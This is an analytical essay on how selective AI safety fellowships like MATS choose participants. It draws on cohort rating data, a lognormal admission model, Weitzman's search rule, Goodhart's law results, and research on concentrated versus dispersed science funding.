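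The limits of these measures help to explain why Kidd and Habryka disagreed about whether MATS fellows had got better or worse, in the comments on *AI safety undervalues founders* in November 2025. Kidd said that the bar for admission kept rising. Habryka replied that the median participant had obviously got worse over the last few cohorts, and that he had assumed MATS knew this and accepted it in order to run larger cohorts. He said that half the participants couldn't really explain why AI might be an existential risk by the end of a programme.

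Kidd replied that the acceptance rate had fallen from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025, or about 7% counting only applicants who completed every stage. He added that measures of technical ability, such as mentors' ratings, job placements and coding scores, had consistently increased. Based on his own experience, he thought the claim about half the participants was wrong.

A lower acceptance rate improves a cohort more when MATS selects more accurately. If the applicant pool hadn't changed, going from the top 33% to the top 4.3% would raise the average fellow's ability by about one standard deviation among applicants with perfect selection, and by about 0.3 with a validity of 0.3. In the second case, if the average applicant had become weaker by more than 0.3 standard deviations since 2022, the average fellow would be weaker too, despite the lower rate. Applications have grown enough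 that a shift of this size is possible, but nobody has measured it. Kidd accepted that the rate wasn't counter-evidence by itself.

On ratings, the later analysis gives him only partial support. The table comes from MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?*

| Cohort | Fellows rated | Average rating out of 10 | Rated 8 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 95 | 7.20 | 22% |
| 7.0 | 76 | 7.34 | 33% |
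| 8.0 | 106 | 7.16 | 25% |
| 9.0 | 93 | 7.52 | 40% |

Cohort 9.0 took place after the argument was made, and the averages for the three cohorts before it don't rise consistently. But Kidd was talking about technical ability, and these averages also include knowledge of AI safety and mission alignment. MATS describes the distribution as remarkably stable, with 25 to 35% of fellows highly rated, but the actual range was 22 to 40%. The increase between the last two cohorts is a little larger than chance would usually produce.

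Fellows could also have become better or worse while their ratings stayed steady. Mentors may compare fellows with others they have supervised, so a rise in the general standard would not raise the average rating. The mentors have also changed. Habryka suspected that MATS had simply taken on more mentors who wanted little besides machine-learning skill, and asked whether Kidd had ratings over time for each mentor. Kidd said the suspicion was basically correct. He said that more and more mentors cared mainly about how well a fellow carries out research, which he considered a good thing.

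Habryka and Kidd were judging fellows by different standards. Habryka wanted people who understand why AI is dangerous and can work out which problems matter. Kidd replied that most of the technical mentors Habryka rated highly seemed to care mainly about research ability and to think people could learn strategy and research taste on the job. He was content for fellows to spend more time on experiments than on strategy documents, though he expected that strategic knowledge might become more valuable again as AI systems take over routine experiments. Fellows may have become better engineers and worse strategists, in which case both men would be right about the facts and disagree only about which skill the field needs.

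Another mentor, who had looked at the posters at a recent programme, thought most of the projects were rather shallow. This mentor blamed incentives more than the fellows' ability. Even when mentors want fellows to spend their time thinking, a fellow's career benefits most from a project that others can easily assess. For the next cohort, the mentor had chosen people who seemed happy to think without producing much.

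MATS could settle part of the dispute with data it already has. It could compare each cohort's average rating for knowledge of AI safety, using only ratings from mentors who took part in several programmes, to see whether the decline that Habryka described is real. A short written test on the main arguments about AI risk, with the same questions for every cohort, would be better because it wouldn't depend on the mentors' standards.

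### A student fellowship in London

The effective altruism society at the London School of Economics (LSE) made a similar comparison on a much smaller scale. Its fellowship was an introductory discussion course, not a research programme. The organisers turned down about 60% of applicants and later compared the fellows' application scores with how well they contributed to discussions and how involved they were in the society.

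Applicants answered a written questionnaire and then joined a group interview, in which four to six of them discussed an article, a numerical puzzle and a moral trade-off while a facilitator took notes. The total score explained about 35% of the variance in fellows' overall performance, a correlation of roughly 0.6. Nearly all of this predictive power came from the interview. Fellows who scored one standard deviation higher in the interview scored, on average, about three quarters of a standard deviation higher in later discussions. Marks for altruism, career prospects, open-mindedness and commitment, all based on the written answers, did not detectably predict overall performance, but previous knowledge of effective altruism did.

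The society concluded that it should rely almost entirely on the interview. Its sample was too small to support that conclusion, and some of the results look like noise. High marks on the written application were associated with much *less* involvement in the society. Entering each mark separately raised the variance explained to 69%, as expected when several features are added to data on a handful of people. The total score did not predict involvement, and an earlier study of a similar fellowship at Yale found the same.

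The LSE interview was much like the discussions it was meant to predict, an advantage that MATS's coding test lacked. In both programmes, the signals that least resembled the later activity were the least useful. For a research fellowship, the equivalent of the LSE interview would be a few weeks of supervised research, which requires far more resources than an hour's conversation.

### Recognised geniuses from other fields

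Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued in June 2022 against relying on recruits of widely recognised ability, such as prize-winning mathematicians. He wrote in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* that a funder could not pay a group of famous geniuses $5 million each and expect great work on alignment.

He gave three reasons. Such people proved themselves in fields where it soon becomes clear whether a result is good, and they might not do as well without that feedback. They also chose fields where others would easily recognise their talent, even if the world needed them more elsewhere. Finally, the ability that alignment requires is rare, so any given genius probably lacks it. He added that neither these newcomers nor their funders could tell good alignment work from bad.

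Yudkowsky granted that very talented people, especially those in their twenties who are genuinely interested and have done the reading, are more likely to make a core contribution than someone chosen at random. That makes evidence of talent elsewhere useful to a recruiter, because it improves the odds. His claim is about how much the odds improve, and he offered no data on that.

A study could test Yudkowsky's view by recording the earlier achievements of people who move into alignment from other fields, then following their work. Some would join projects with quick feedback, such as improving a model's score on a benchmark. Others would work on problems where nobody knows for years whether an idea is right. If Yudkowsky is correct, earlier achievement should predict success much better in the first group. The study would need about 135 people in each group to have an 80% chance of telling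 a correlation of 0.5 from one of 0.2. That is feasible for a field that trains 2,000 people a year, though few of them will already be recognised as geniuses.

Deciding who succeeded is harder. Publications and citations are unsuitable measures because they reward the easily recognised achievement that Yudkowsky distrusts. Judges could grade the work without knowing who did it, as long as they included people from both sides of disputes like the one between Habryka and Kidd. If the judges couldn't agree on which work was good, the study would provide little evidence about geniuses, but the disagreement would support Yudkowsky's broader complaint that the field cannot recognise progress.

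He preferred to pay for research by promising large rewards afterwards to whoever produces good work, which would not require anyone to predict talent. Funders would still have to judge quality, but they would be judging finished work. Researchers would have to support themselves in the meantime, which many able people can't afford to do.

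## How many people to admit when selection is unreliable

Kulveit thought that the less an organisation trusts its judgement of talent, the more people it should admit. A simple model illustrates when he is right, though its numbers are assumed, not measured from any programme.

### The model

Suppose that impact is lognormal with σ = 1.5, as in the running example. Selectors give each applicant a score. The scores follow a bell curve and have a correlation of r with the logarithm of impact. The programme admits the fraction p of applicants with the highest scores, so its cut-off, z, is the point on a standard bell curve with a fraction p above it. The people it admits then account for

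share of the pool's impact = Φ(rσ − z)

where Φ is again the fraction of a standard bell curve below a given point.

As in the derivation of the top 1% share, weighting applicants by their impact moves the bell curve of log impact up by σ standard deviations. Scores rise by only r standard deviations for each standard deviation of log impact, so the score curve moves up by rσ. The cut-off does not move, so it is now z − rσ above the centre of the weighted score curve, and the fraction of that curve above the cut-off is Φ(rσ − z).

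For the top 5%, z is 1.645. With r = 0.5 the share is Φ(0.75 − 1.645), or about 19%.

| Validity of the signal | Top 5% | Top 10% | Top 20% | Top 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 9% | 16% | 29% | 62% |
| 0.5 | 19% | 30% | 46% | 77% |
| 0.8 | 33% | 47% | 64% | 88% |
| 1 | 44% | 59% | 74% | 93% |

With r = 0.5, the top-ranked 5% of applicants have nearly four times the impact of a random 5%, but the people turned away still account for 81% of the total impact. As in the earlier example of 1,000 applicants, they include most of the exceptional ones.

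A validity of 0.5 may be optimistic for written applications. MATS's written applications came close to that figure in only one of three cohorts, and only as a predictor of mentors' ratings.

### When heavy tails favour selectivity

In the formula, r and σ appear only as a product, which is the spread of predicted impact, just as σ is the spread of realised impact. With r = 0.5 and σ = 1.5, predicted impact has a spread of 0.75. The top 1% by realised impact account for 20% of total impact, but the top 1% by predicted impact are expected to account for less than 6%.

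The next table shows how much of the pool's impact the top 5% of scorers account for as the tail gets heavier.

| Spread of realised impact | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.5 | 5.5% | 8.2% | 10.7% |
| σ = 0.87 (physicists' citations) | 6.0% | 11.3% | 17.1% |
| σ = 1.5 | 6.7% | 18.5% | 32.8% |
| σ = 2 | 7.4% | 26.0% | 48.2% |

A heavier tail makes selection more valuable if the signal is useful. At r = 0.8, raising σ from 0.5 to 1.5 triples the share of total impact that comes from the top 5% of applicants ranked by signal, so a selective programme loses much less impact by rejecting everyone else. At r = 0.1, the top 5% account for little more than 5% of the impact, however heavy the tail is.

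When the selection signal is poor, a heavier tail favours breadth. It raises the average applicant's impact, but selectors can't tell which applicants account for the increase, so the only way to gain much from it is to admit more people. The average is 1.13 times the median at σ = 0.5 and 3.1 times at σ = 1.5. If the median applicant has the same impact in both cases, someone chosen at random has 2.7 times the expected impact in the more unequal field.

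Heavy tails can therefore support Ngo or the people he disagrees with, depending on how well selectors can judge talent. MATS took Ngo's side in *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, defending its demanding application process partly by arguing that most of the programme's expected impact comes from the most promising applicants. It accepted 15% of 429 applicants that winter. For the top 15% to hold half of the pool's expected impact at σ = 1.5, the signal would need a validity of about 0.69, higher than any validity in MATS's later data.

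### The last person admitted

A programme can't decide how many people to admit from the share of impact it captures alone, because admitting everyone captures all of it. It also needs to compare the cost of one more place with the impact the next person would add.

Applicants who score exactly z still differ a great deal in impact. Their log impact has an average rσz above that of the whole pool and a variance of σ²(1 − r²). Their expected impact, as a multiple of the pool's average, is therefore

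exp(rσz − r²σ²/2)

With r = 0.5, the last person admitted has 2.6 times the average applicant's expected impact if the programme takes 5% of applicants, 2.0 times if it takes 10%, 1.4 times if it takes 20%, and 0.75 times if it takes half. The programme should keep admitting people until the last person's expected impact falls to the cost of a place, measured in the same units.

| Cost of a place, as a multiple of the average applicant's impact | Share to admit at r = 0.2 | At r = 0.5 | At r = 0.8 |
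|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98% | 71% | 49% |
| 1 | 44% | 35% | 27% |
| 2 | 0.7% | 10% | 12% |
| 3 | almost nobody | 3% | 6% |

When the signal is weak, the decision is nearly all or nothing. The programme should take almost everyone if the average applicant is worth twice the cost of a place, and almost no one if the average applicant is worth half the cost. Kulveit's advice is right only in the first case. He partly allowed for this by suggesting cheaper kinds of support for larger groups.

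The rule concerns the last person admitted, whose expected impact can be well below the programme's average. With r = 0.5, the top 5% average 3.7 times the pool's average impact, but the next 5% average only 2.2 times. If a programme that admitted the top 5% doubled its intake based on its past results, the added participants would have less impact on average than those results suggested.

Nobody can reliably estimate an average applicant's impact, but some of the costs of admitting one are known. For winter 2027, MATS (2026) offers participants $6,400 a month, plus up to $16,000 a month for computing on technical tracks. Over 12 weeks that comes to at most about $62,000 each, before housing, meals, travel and mentors' time. Mentors' time may be the largest cost. In the winter 2023–24 programme, 95% of mentors said that supervising another scholar would have taken time from their own projects.

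MATS applied a version of the marginal rule that winter, when it had too little money to give every mentor as many scholars as they wanted. It offered each place to whichever mentor would gain most from one more scholar. An experienced mentor might get four scholars before a less experienced one got any, but a new mentor's first scholar could come before an experienced mentor's eighth.

MATS also cut its stipend from $40 to $30 an hour, which paid for about 18 more scholars. Former scholars had said in a survey that they would have accepted less. As MATS acknowledged, the survey couldn't include anyone who had stayed away because the stipend was too low, so the cut might have weakened the pool.

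### More applicants or more places

The model can also be used to compare the two meanings of "recruit broadly". Suppose a programme has 2,000 applicants and 100 places, roughly the proportions of MATS's summer 2026 round. It could attract 4,000 applicants for the same 100 places, or offer 200 places to the same 2,000 applicants.

| Validity of the signal | Gain in admitted impact from doubling the applicants | Gain from doubling the places |
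|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 8% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 22% | 60% |
| 0.8 | 36% | 42% |
| 1 | 46% | 33% |

As selection improves, adding applicants helps more and adding places helps less. At r = 0.5, doubling the places adds almost three times as much impact as doubling the applicants, but it doubles the cost of running the programme.

Outreach could still be the better use of money. At r = 0.5, an extra place adds about as much as 55 extra applicants. If a place costs $62,000, attracting and assessing another applicant is worthwhile up to about $1,100. Processing a form costs far less than that, and MATS (2026) tells summer 2026 applicants that most people finish the first form in an hour or two. Later stages with interviews and tests cost more, and applying also takes up applicants' time. If an application takes 12 hours, 2,000 extra applicants spend 24,000 hours applying, or about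 12 years of full-time work, and at least 1,900 of every 2,000 applicants will get no place.

All these figures assume that the new applicants resemble the original ones, and the gain from outreach depends heavily on this. If the extra 2,000 applicants were weaker by half a standard deviation of log impact, their average impact would be a little less than half that of the original applicants. With r = 0.5, taking the 100 highest scorers from the combined pool would then produce about 4% less impact than before outreach, because some of the weaker newcomers would score well by luck and displace stronger people with slightly lower scores. Selectors who knew which applicants came from outreach could require higher scores from them, but the gain from outreach would still be less than 2%.

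Outreach to able people who have never heard of the field could have the opposite result. The missing inventors Bell and colleagues described were apparently no weaker than the people who did become inventors. Under the model, outreach aimed at promising groups is therefore better than outreach that simply maximises applications.

### Trials before places

A programme can give many people a cheap trial and then offer an expensive place to the few who do best, rather than deciding from applications alone.

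*Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) works out how to search when each option costs something to investigate and the searcher keeps only the best one found. In its example, Pandora faces closed boxes, each with its own opening cost and distribution of prizes. A box's "reservation price" is the value of a guaranteed prize that would make her indifferent between taking it and opening the box. She should open boxes in descending order of reservation price and stop once she has found a prize worth more than the reservation price of every box still closed.

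If a box holds a prize R with probability q and is otherwise empty, costs c to open and reveals its contents at once, then

reservation price = R − c/q

Suppose a trial costs 1 unit. One candidate has a 50% chance of being worth 10 units, and another has a 5% chance of being worth 100. Both are worth 5 units on average, but their reservation prices are 8 and 80. A searcher looking for one person should try the second candidate first, because a success would end the search, and after a failure the steadier candidate would still be available.

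In Weitzman's example, a company can develop either of two technologies and will use only the better one. The first costs 15 and saves either 100 or 55 with equal probability. The second costs 20, takes twice as long, and has a 20% chance of saving 240 and an 80% chance of saving nothing. With interest at 10% per period, the first has an expected value of 55.5 on its own and the second only 19.7. Yet the company's expected gain is slightly higher if it starts with the second (56.3) than if it starts with the first (55.9).

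A box's bad outcomes don't affect how early Pandora should open it, because she can discard a disappointing prize. If the company could develop only one technology, it should choose the safe one. Being able to reject people after a trial therefore makes risky candidates more attractive. But this holds only if a failed trial does no lasting harm, and some of the worst entrants to AI safety might do their harm after a programme has let them go.

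Weitzman's rule can't determine how large a trial group should be. It applies to a search for one winner that investigates one option at a time, while fellowships try many people at once and keep several. Weitzman acknowledged that the rule doesn't generalise easily.

The admission model gives a rough answer. Suppose again that 2,000 people apply for 100 places and applications have a validity of 0.5. The programme gives the top 400 a trial, and the trial and application together have a validity of 0.7, a figure chosen for illustration.

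| Way of choosing 100 people | Share of the pool's impact |
|---|---|
| Applications alone | 19% |
| A trial for the top 400 | 26% |
| A trial for all 2,000 | 28% |

Giving a trial to one applicant in five brings most of the benefit of giving one to everybody. To reach 26% using applications alone, the programme would need about 165 places, which is 65 more than it needs with the 400 trials. The trials are therefore better value than extra places if each trial costs less than about a sixth as much as a place.

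A programme can also choose between short trials for many people and long trials for a few. Companies that test changes to their websites face a similar choice. *A/B Testing* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2018) shows that many small tests are the better strategy when most of the gains come from rare, large successes that a small test can detect, rather than from typical innovations. A fellowship may not meet that condition, because an exceptional researcher may not stand out after a few weeks, however large their eventual contribution.

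### Staged selection at MATS

Neel Nanda, who leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, selects his MATS fellows in three steps. He asks applicants to spend about 12 hours on a research problem of their choice and write up what they learned (*Neel Nanda MATS applications open due Aug 29*). About 32 people then join a paid five-week online programme, where they prepare part-time for three weeks and work full-time on a research project in pairs for two. The eight or so with the best projects go on to 12 weeks of research in person. Ha (2025) announced the same numbers for the next round in *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!*.

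The trial saves much supervision time. Nanda meets each pair for an hour and a half a week during the research phase, so eight people take six hours of his week, and 32 would take 24. The trial saves less of the participants' time. If part-time means half-time, it takes each participant the equivalent of 3.5 full-time weeks, more than a quarter of the research phase. Whether the trial is below the break-even point of one sixth therefore depends on how much of the resources for each place go to supervision.

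People who don't advance past the trial may still benefit. According to Nanda, the median participant rates the trial as 1.5 to 2.5 times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done. In cohort 8.0, five people who left after the trial found other MATS mentors, and he helped eight to ten write papers based on their projects. But he warns that some participants find the competition very stressful.

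Nanda says that his selection is still very noisy. Judging people in pairs must add to the noise, because a strong partner can make a weak one look better. But he has unusually good data for measuring the noise, since the people he turned down after the trial have project results and, in many cases, later papers. He could compare their later work with that of people who narrowly passed, though the extra mentoring would favour those who passed.

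After the main programme, MATS offers an extension of 6 to 12 months. About 75% of fellows continue into it, after a mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of their work. MATS's *Summer 2026* reports that roughly 80% of applicants to the extension are accepted.

So MATS selects most strictly when it knows least, admitting about one applicant in 18, and least strictly after observing fellows for 12 weeks. A mild cut at that later stage can still be sensible. If fellows varied as much as the people in the running example, and the review had a validity of 0.5, the rejected fifth would account for less than 6% of the group's expected impact. But the extension takes up about 60% of all the time fellows spend at MATS. Under the model, it seems better to move some of the selection from the application to a later stage, which MATS could do by trying more people for a shorter period before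 offering a full fellowship.

Results from the extension can't show whether the review chooses well, because MATS doesn't report how the people it turned down fared. It does report that 75% of the scholars in its spring 2024 extension published a paper, a forum post or some code.

### "Maybe amazing" and "probably good"

How selectors read an application matters as much as how many they admit. Ben Kuhn, who set up a hiring process for engineers at the company Wave, advises anyone searching for outliers to filter for "maybe amazing" instead of "probably good". He thinks the traits of potential outliers often differ from those of reliably good candidates, so a process that gets better at finding good people may get worse at finding exceptional ones.

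If impact is lognormally distributed, it can be sensible to choose the candidate who will probably do worse. Suppose that selectors are fairly sure about one candidate, whose impact has a median of 2 and a σ (the standard deviation of log impact) of 0.5, and much less sure about another, with a median of 1 and a σ of 1.5. The first will turn out better two times out of three. But the second has a higher expected impact, 3.1 compared with 2.3, because of the small chance of a very large success. Selectors who rank people by median impact will choose the first candidate, despite the lower expected impact.

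Kuhn is especially critical of hiring processes that let any interviewer veto a candidate. They favour people without obvious weaknesses, whereas many of the outstanding people he knows have serious ones they have learned to work around. His example is Wave's chief executive, whom he considers by far the strongest leader he has worked with, but whose explanations some colleagues found hard to follow. If each of five interviewers independently has a 20% chance of objecting to a candidate with such a weakness, about two thirds of these candidates will be rejected.

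Weaknesses are easier to see than strengths, so selectors are tempted to reject people for their weaknesses. Kuhn says Y Combinator's partners thought Airbnb's idea was terrible but backed the founders for their determination. By 2021, Airbnb made up about a sixth of the value of all the companies Y Combinator had funded.

These are anecdotes about successes, and Kuhn concedes that selectors can seldom check whether their filters work because they never see what rejected candidates would have done. His advice also works best when a failure does little harm. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* quotes the opposite policy, which prefers rejecting a strong participant to admitting a weak one because mentors' time is scarce. The marginal rule allows for both concerns. An uncertain candidate deserves a place if their expected impact, including the small chance of something exceptional and any chance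 of serious harm, exceeds the value of the resources the place uses.

### When the highest scores are mostly errors

Another danger of looking for outliers is that an extreme score may come from an extreme error. In the admission model, a higher score always means a better candidate on average, but this depends on the errors following a bell curve.

In *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (2023), Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa studied Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people make it a target. They treated a measurement as the sum of true quality and an independent error, and asked how good the cases with the highest measurements really are.

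If a score is the sum of quality and error, and both follow standard bell curves, a very high score usually comes from a fairly high value of each. A total of 6 is about 8,000 times as likely to come from two 3s as from a 6 and a 0. Heavy tails reverse this. If the probability of a value x is proportional to exp(−√x), for example, a total of 100 is about 60 times as likely to come from a 100 and a 0 as from two 50s. Nearly all of an extreme score then comes from either quality or error, usually whichever has the heavier tail.

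*Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, their technical follow-up, proves two results:

- Suppose that the error has a heavy tail, such as a lognormal or a power law, and that quality has a sufficiently lighter one. As the cut-off rises, the expected quality of those above it falls back to the average of the whole pool.
- If the error's tail is lighter than any exponential, as a bell curve's is, and quality has no upper limit, then expected quality rises without limit as the cut-off rises.

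*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) later extended the analysis to AI systems trained on human feedback, but the basic argument applies to any selection by a flawed score.

Selectors can face this problem even when impact is heavy-tailed, because it depends on how quality and error are distributed on the scoring scale. In the admission model, scores track the logarithm of impact, which follows a bell curve, so even occasional large errors can dominate the top scores.

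Suppose that one applicant in 100 gains three standard deviations for reasons unrelated to quality, perhaps because an AI tool wrote the application or a coach knew the test. Everyone else's score has a validity of 0.5. In a pool of 2,000, about 18 of the 100 highest scorers owe their position to the boost, and the 100 average 3.4 times the pool's impact, instead of the 3.7 times they would average without any boosts. Eight or nine of the ten highest scorers have had the boost, and those ten average only 2.9 times the pool's impact. Admitting only the top ten therefore yields less impact per person than admitting all 100. A fixed boost isn't strictly a heavy tail, but it has the same effect over the range of scores that selectors see. Such boosts are a realistic worry, because applicants have used AI tools to cheat on MATS's test of research taste.

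Thomas and Kwa call it a strong assumption that quality and error are independent. One reader found it implausible because a measure usually fails in unusual cases that nobody had in mind when choosing it, such as an applicant who tries to manipulate the selectors. If the assumption holds, selection at worst achieves nothing, but if it fails, the highest scorers can be worse than people chosen at random.

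Even thin-tailed errors can make selection fail if they depend on quality. Thomas and Kwa give a counterexample in which quality follows a standard bell curve. Scores are exact for people more than one standard deviation from the average, while everyone else's score has an error with a standard deviation of 2. The highest scores then come almost entirely from mediocre people with lucky errors, so the top of the list is useless for finding outstanding people, even though their own scores are exact.

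Selectors can check the highest scores with a second method whose errors have different causes. For example, a polished application and a good result in a supervised project are unlikely to be misleading for the same reason. A programme can also treat all scores above a certain level as equal and use a trial to choose among those applicants, so that nobody gets a place just for having the highest score.

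## What science has gained from backing many people or few

The admission model adds up each researcher's impact separately, as if no researcher depended on the work of others. But if exceptional researchers rely on a large body of ordinary work, a field that admits only exceptional people will get less out of them too. Sociologists of science have argued since the 1970s about whether exceptional researchers do rely on such work. Other researchers have since compared large grants for a few scientists with small grants for many.

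### The Ortega hypothesis

The Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset wrote in *The Revolt of the Masses* that experimental science owed much of its progress to men "astoundingly mediocre, and even less than mediocre", in the translation printed by The Spectator (1972). The Ortega hypothesis, named after this remark, holds that great discoveries would be impossible without the accumulated small, specialised results of ordinary scientists. The rival Newton hypothesis, named after Isaac Newton's line about standing on the shoulders of giants, holds that great work builds mainly on earlier great work.

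In *The Ortega Hypothesis* (1972), the sociologists Jonathan and Stephen Cole used citations to test whether scientific progress depends on the minor work of many scientists or the major work of a few. They looked at whose work American university physicists cited, assuming that scientists cite what they use. If minor work were essential, important papers should often cite it. The Coles found instead that later discoveries rested on the work of a fairly small number of physicists, and that even minor papers drew disproportionately on the work of eminent scientists. They suggested that science could manage with fewer scientists. Other researchers repeated the analysis in criminology and sociology with similar results, although the sociology version started from only five highly cited articles.

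Even if the Coles were right about who produces the important work, science could shrink without losing much only if somebody could identify these people in advance. In the admission model, halving a field reduces its impact by 7% when selection is perfect, but by 23% when selection has a validity of 0.5.

### What citations leave out

Turner and Chubin proposed a third explanation, the Ecclesiastes hypothesis, named after the biblical book in which time and chance happen to everyone. They argued that scientific advances come largely from chance, in a process like evolution. If so, fewer scientists would mean fewer attempts at an advance.

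Other critics concluded that the data were faulty and the assumptions unsupported, and recommended suspending any policy based on the results. A reference list doesn't include the technician who got the instrument working or the colleague who talked the author out of a bad idea. A famous paper may also incorporate a dozen minor results, and everyone then cites it instead of the earlier work.

Scientists also cite papers they haven't read. Researchers in the Ortega debate used citations to measure influence. Hoerman and Nowicke (1995), in *Secondary and Tertiary Citing*, traced the references within that debate and found persistent errors, which they took as evidence that the researchers were citing works without examining them.

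Bornmann, de Moya Anegón and Leydesdorff (2010), in *Do Scientific Advancements Lean on the Shoulders of Giants?*, ran a far larger test, using about 870,000 papers published in 2003 in the life, health, physical and social sciences, with 9.8 million references. They sorted the citing and cited papers into six classes by citation count, with the most-cited 1% at the top. Under the Ortega hypothesis, top and middling papers should cite middling work equally often. Under the Newton hypothesis, top papers should cite other top papers more than middling papers do. If advances came from chance, there should be no pattern.

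In all four fields, top papers cited other top papers more than ordinary papers did. The difference was large in the life and health sciences, and much smaller in the physical and especially the social sciences. Since researchers might cite famous papers out of habit, Bornmann and colleagues repeated the analysis using only references to papers from 2002. The results barely changed, even though hardly anyone publishing in 2003 could have known which of those papers would become famous. People publishing in 2003 could still have known which authors were already famous, so this check doesn't remove the effect of reputation.

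The Ortega hypothesis can also be true even if top and middling papers differ in what they cite. Suppose top papers take 30% of their references from top work and 30% from middling work, while middling papers take 20% and 40%. This fits the Newton hypothesis, but the top papers still cite middling work as often as top work. Bornmann and colleagues acknowledge that a notable part of what top papers cite is middling, and that nobody knows whether the top papers could have been written without it. The database they used also covered only 43% of the references in the life sciences and 3% in the social sciences.

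The results also don't rule out chance. In Kulveit's analogy, prospectors find gold at random, but once one of them finds a lot, others dig nearby, so the next big finds tend to be close to the first. In citation data, this would look like highly cited work building on other highly cited work.

Bornmann and colleagues suggested that, at least in the life and health sciences, funders might do best to concentrate on people who have already published top papers. But citations between papers can't show what those people would do with more money.

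### Large grants and small ones

Fortin and Currie (2013), in *Big Science vs. Little Science*, studied 374 researchers who received grants in 2002 from Canada's main funder of natural science and engineering. They compared the size of each researcher's grants with the papers the researcher published from 2003 to 2006 and the citations to those papers by 2012. They fitted the equation

impact = a × funding^b

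If b is less than 1, doubling a grant less than doubles the impact. Two similar people with half the money each together achieve 2^(1 − b) times as much as one person with all of it. At b = 0.4, the pair produces 52% more. At b = 1 the split makes no difference, and above 1 the single large grant is better.

| Measure of impact | b in animal biology | b in chemistry | b in ecology and evolution |
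|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.39 |
| Citations | 0.76 | 1.14 | 0.73 |
| Citations to the best paper | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Number of very highly cited papers | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.43 |

Fortin and Currie conclude that funders should spread money widely, but their evidence is weaker than that conclusion suggests. Five of their twelve estimates of how impact scales with funding, including all three for citations, are statistically indistinguishable from 1, the value at which impact grows in proportion to funding. Among animal biologists with more than about C$25,000 a year in funding, the estimate for papers was 0.98.

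Their comparison of exceptional papers is more persuasive. A researcher with twice the average grant could expect their best paper to get 58% more citations than that of a researcher with an average grant, but 14% fewer than the best paper from a random pair of researchers with average grants. People with equal funding differed so much that adding a second researcher increased the best paper's citations more than doubling one researcher's grant, as one would expect from taking the best of two draws from a heavy-tailed distribution.

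Researchers whose grants increased did not become more productive on average. The best predictor of a researcher's impact was their impact in the previous four years. This is a reason not to keep increasing productive researchers' grants, but it doesn't mean funders should stop choosing productive researchers.

Fortin and Currie knew about some of the researchers' other grants but not all of their income. The missing money could change their conclusions even if everyone received the same amount, though they argued that it would do so only if people with large grants received less. Suppose two researchers have grants of $30,000 and $60,000, and each gets another $60,000 from elsewhere. If output is exactly proportional to total money, the second researcher produces 33% more with twice the grant, which gives b = 0.42 even though returns don't diminish. In Fortin and Currie's favour, researchers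 who also held health research grants, which were typically much larger, were no more productive than the others.

*Concentration of research funding leads to decreasing marginal returns* (Mongeon, Brodeur and colleagues, 2016) applied the same kind of equation to 12,720 university researchers in Quebec, using their grants from 1998 to 2012. In health and the social sciences, about 20% of the researchers had 80% of the money. The table gives b for all papers and for papers among the 10% most cited in their speciality, with and without outliers.

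| Field | Papers, everyone | Papers, without outliers | Top-cited papers, everyone | Top-cited papers, without outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Natural sciences and engineering | 0.32 | 0.92 | 0.24 | 1.22 |
| Social sciences | 0.19 | 0.64 | 0.08 | 0.38 |

Returns diminish in every field when the data include everyone. But removing just 60 of the 3,142 natural scientists and engineers nearly triples the value for papers, and turns sharply diminishing returns on top-cited papers into increasing ones. The results for this field are unreliable because they depend so heavily on 2% of the sample. This may be partly because the equation uses logarithms. Zero has no logarithm, so Mongeon's team must have somehow adjusted the values for people with no grants or no papers. Their more flexible curves for natural scientists and engineers turn downwards above about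 C$300,000 of funding a year.

The 20 best-funded natural scientists and engineers had about 40 times as much money as their colleagues but published only about five times as many papers. Mongeon and colleagues found that most of the best-funded researchers across all three fields were older people with important administrative jobs. Many of those in natural sciences and engineering were deans or heads of department. Some may have lent their names to applications while colleagues spent the money, in which case the grants paid for more papers than these figures show.

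In *The effectiveness of Japanese public funding to generate emerging topics* (2023), Ohniwa, Takeyasu and Hibino tried to count new ideas instead of citations. They examined 182,810 Japanese grants in life science and medicine that began between 1991 and 2013. PubMed, the main index of papers in these fields, labels papers with standard keywords. Ohniwa's team called a keyword "emerging" if it was among the 5% whose use was growing fastest that year, and counted the emerging keywords in each grant-holder's papers over the next six years.

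Researchers with larger grants each produced more emerging keywords, but grants of less than 5 million yen (about $45,000 at 110 yen to the dollar) produced the most per yen. Ohniwa's team also counted keywords that became at least ten times as common within a decade. The number of these that each researcher produced over the first three years rose with grant size up to 50 million yen and then fell.

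The figures per yen exaggerate the value of small grants because they count everything a grant's holder published as a result of the grant. Suppose every researcher would write ten papers in six years anyway, and every 3 million yen adds one more. A grant of 3 million yen then seems to produce 11 papers, or 3.7 per million yen, and a grant of 30 million seems to produce 20, or 0.7 per million. The small grant looks more than five times as efficient, although each yen adds the same amount in both cases. Ohniwa and colleagues also counted only papers by the researcher in charge, which probably leaves out more of the output of large projects than of small ones.

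### The wider evidence on grant size

*Concentration or dispersal of research funding?* (Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen, 2019) reviewed the literature up to March 2018 and found 19 studies that related grant size to research performance. Seventeen reported a negative relationship, no relationship, or returns that levelled off or diminished above some size. The other two found that more money went with better results, but did not check whether the gains shrank for the largest grants.

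That count combines findings with different practical implications. Jeremy Berg, for example, found that output from American laboratories rose only modestly once funding passed $250,000 to $300,000, and fell above about $750,000. This supports avoiding very large grants, but not giving everyone a small one. A study of mental health grants found diminishing returns only above about $4.5 million. Aagaard and colleagues themselves conclude that grants can be too small as well as too large.

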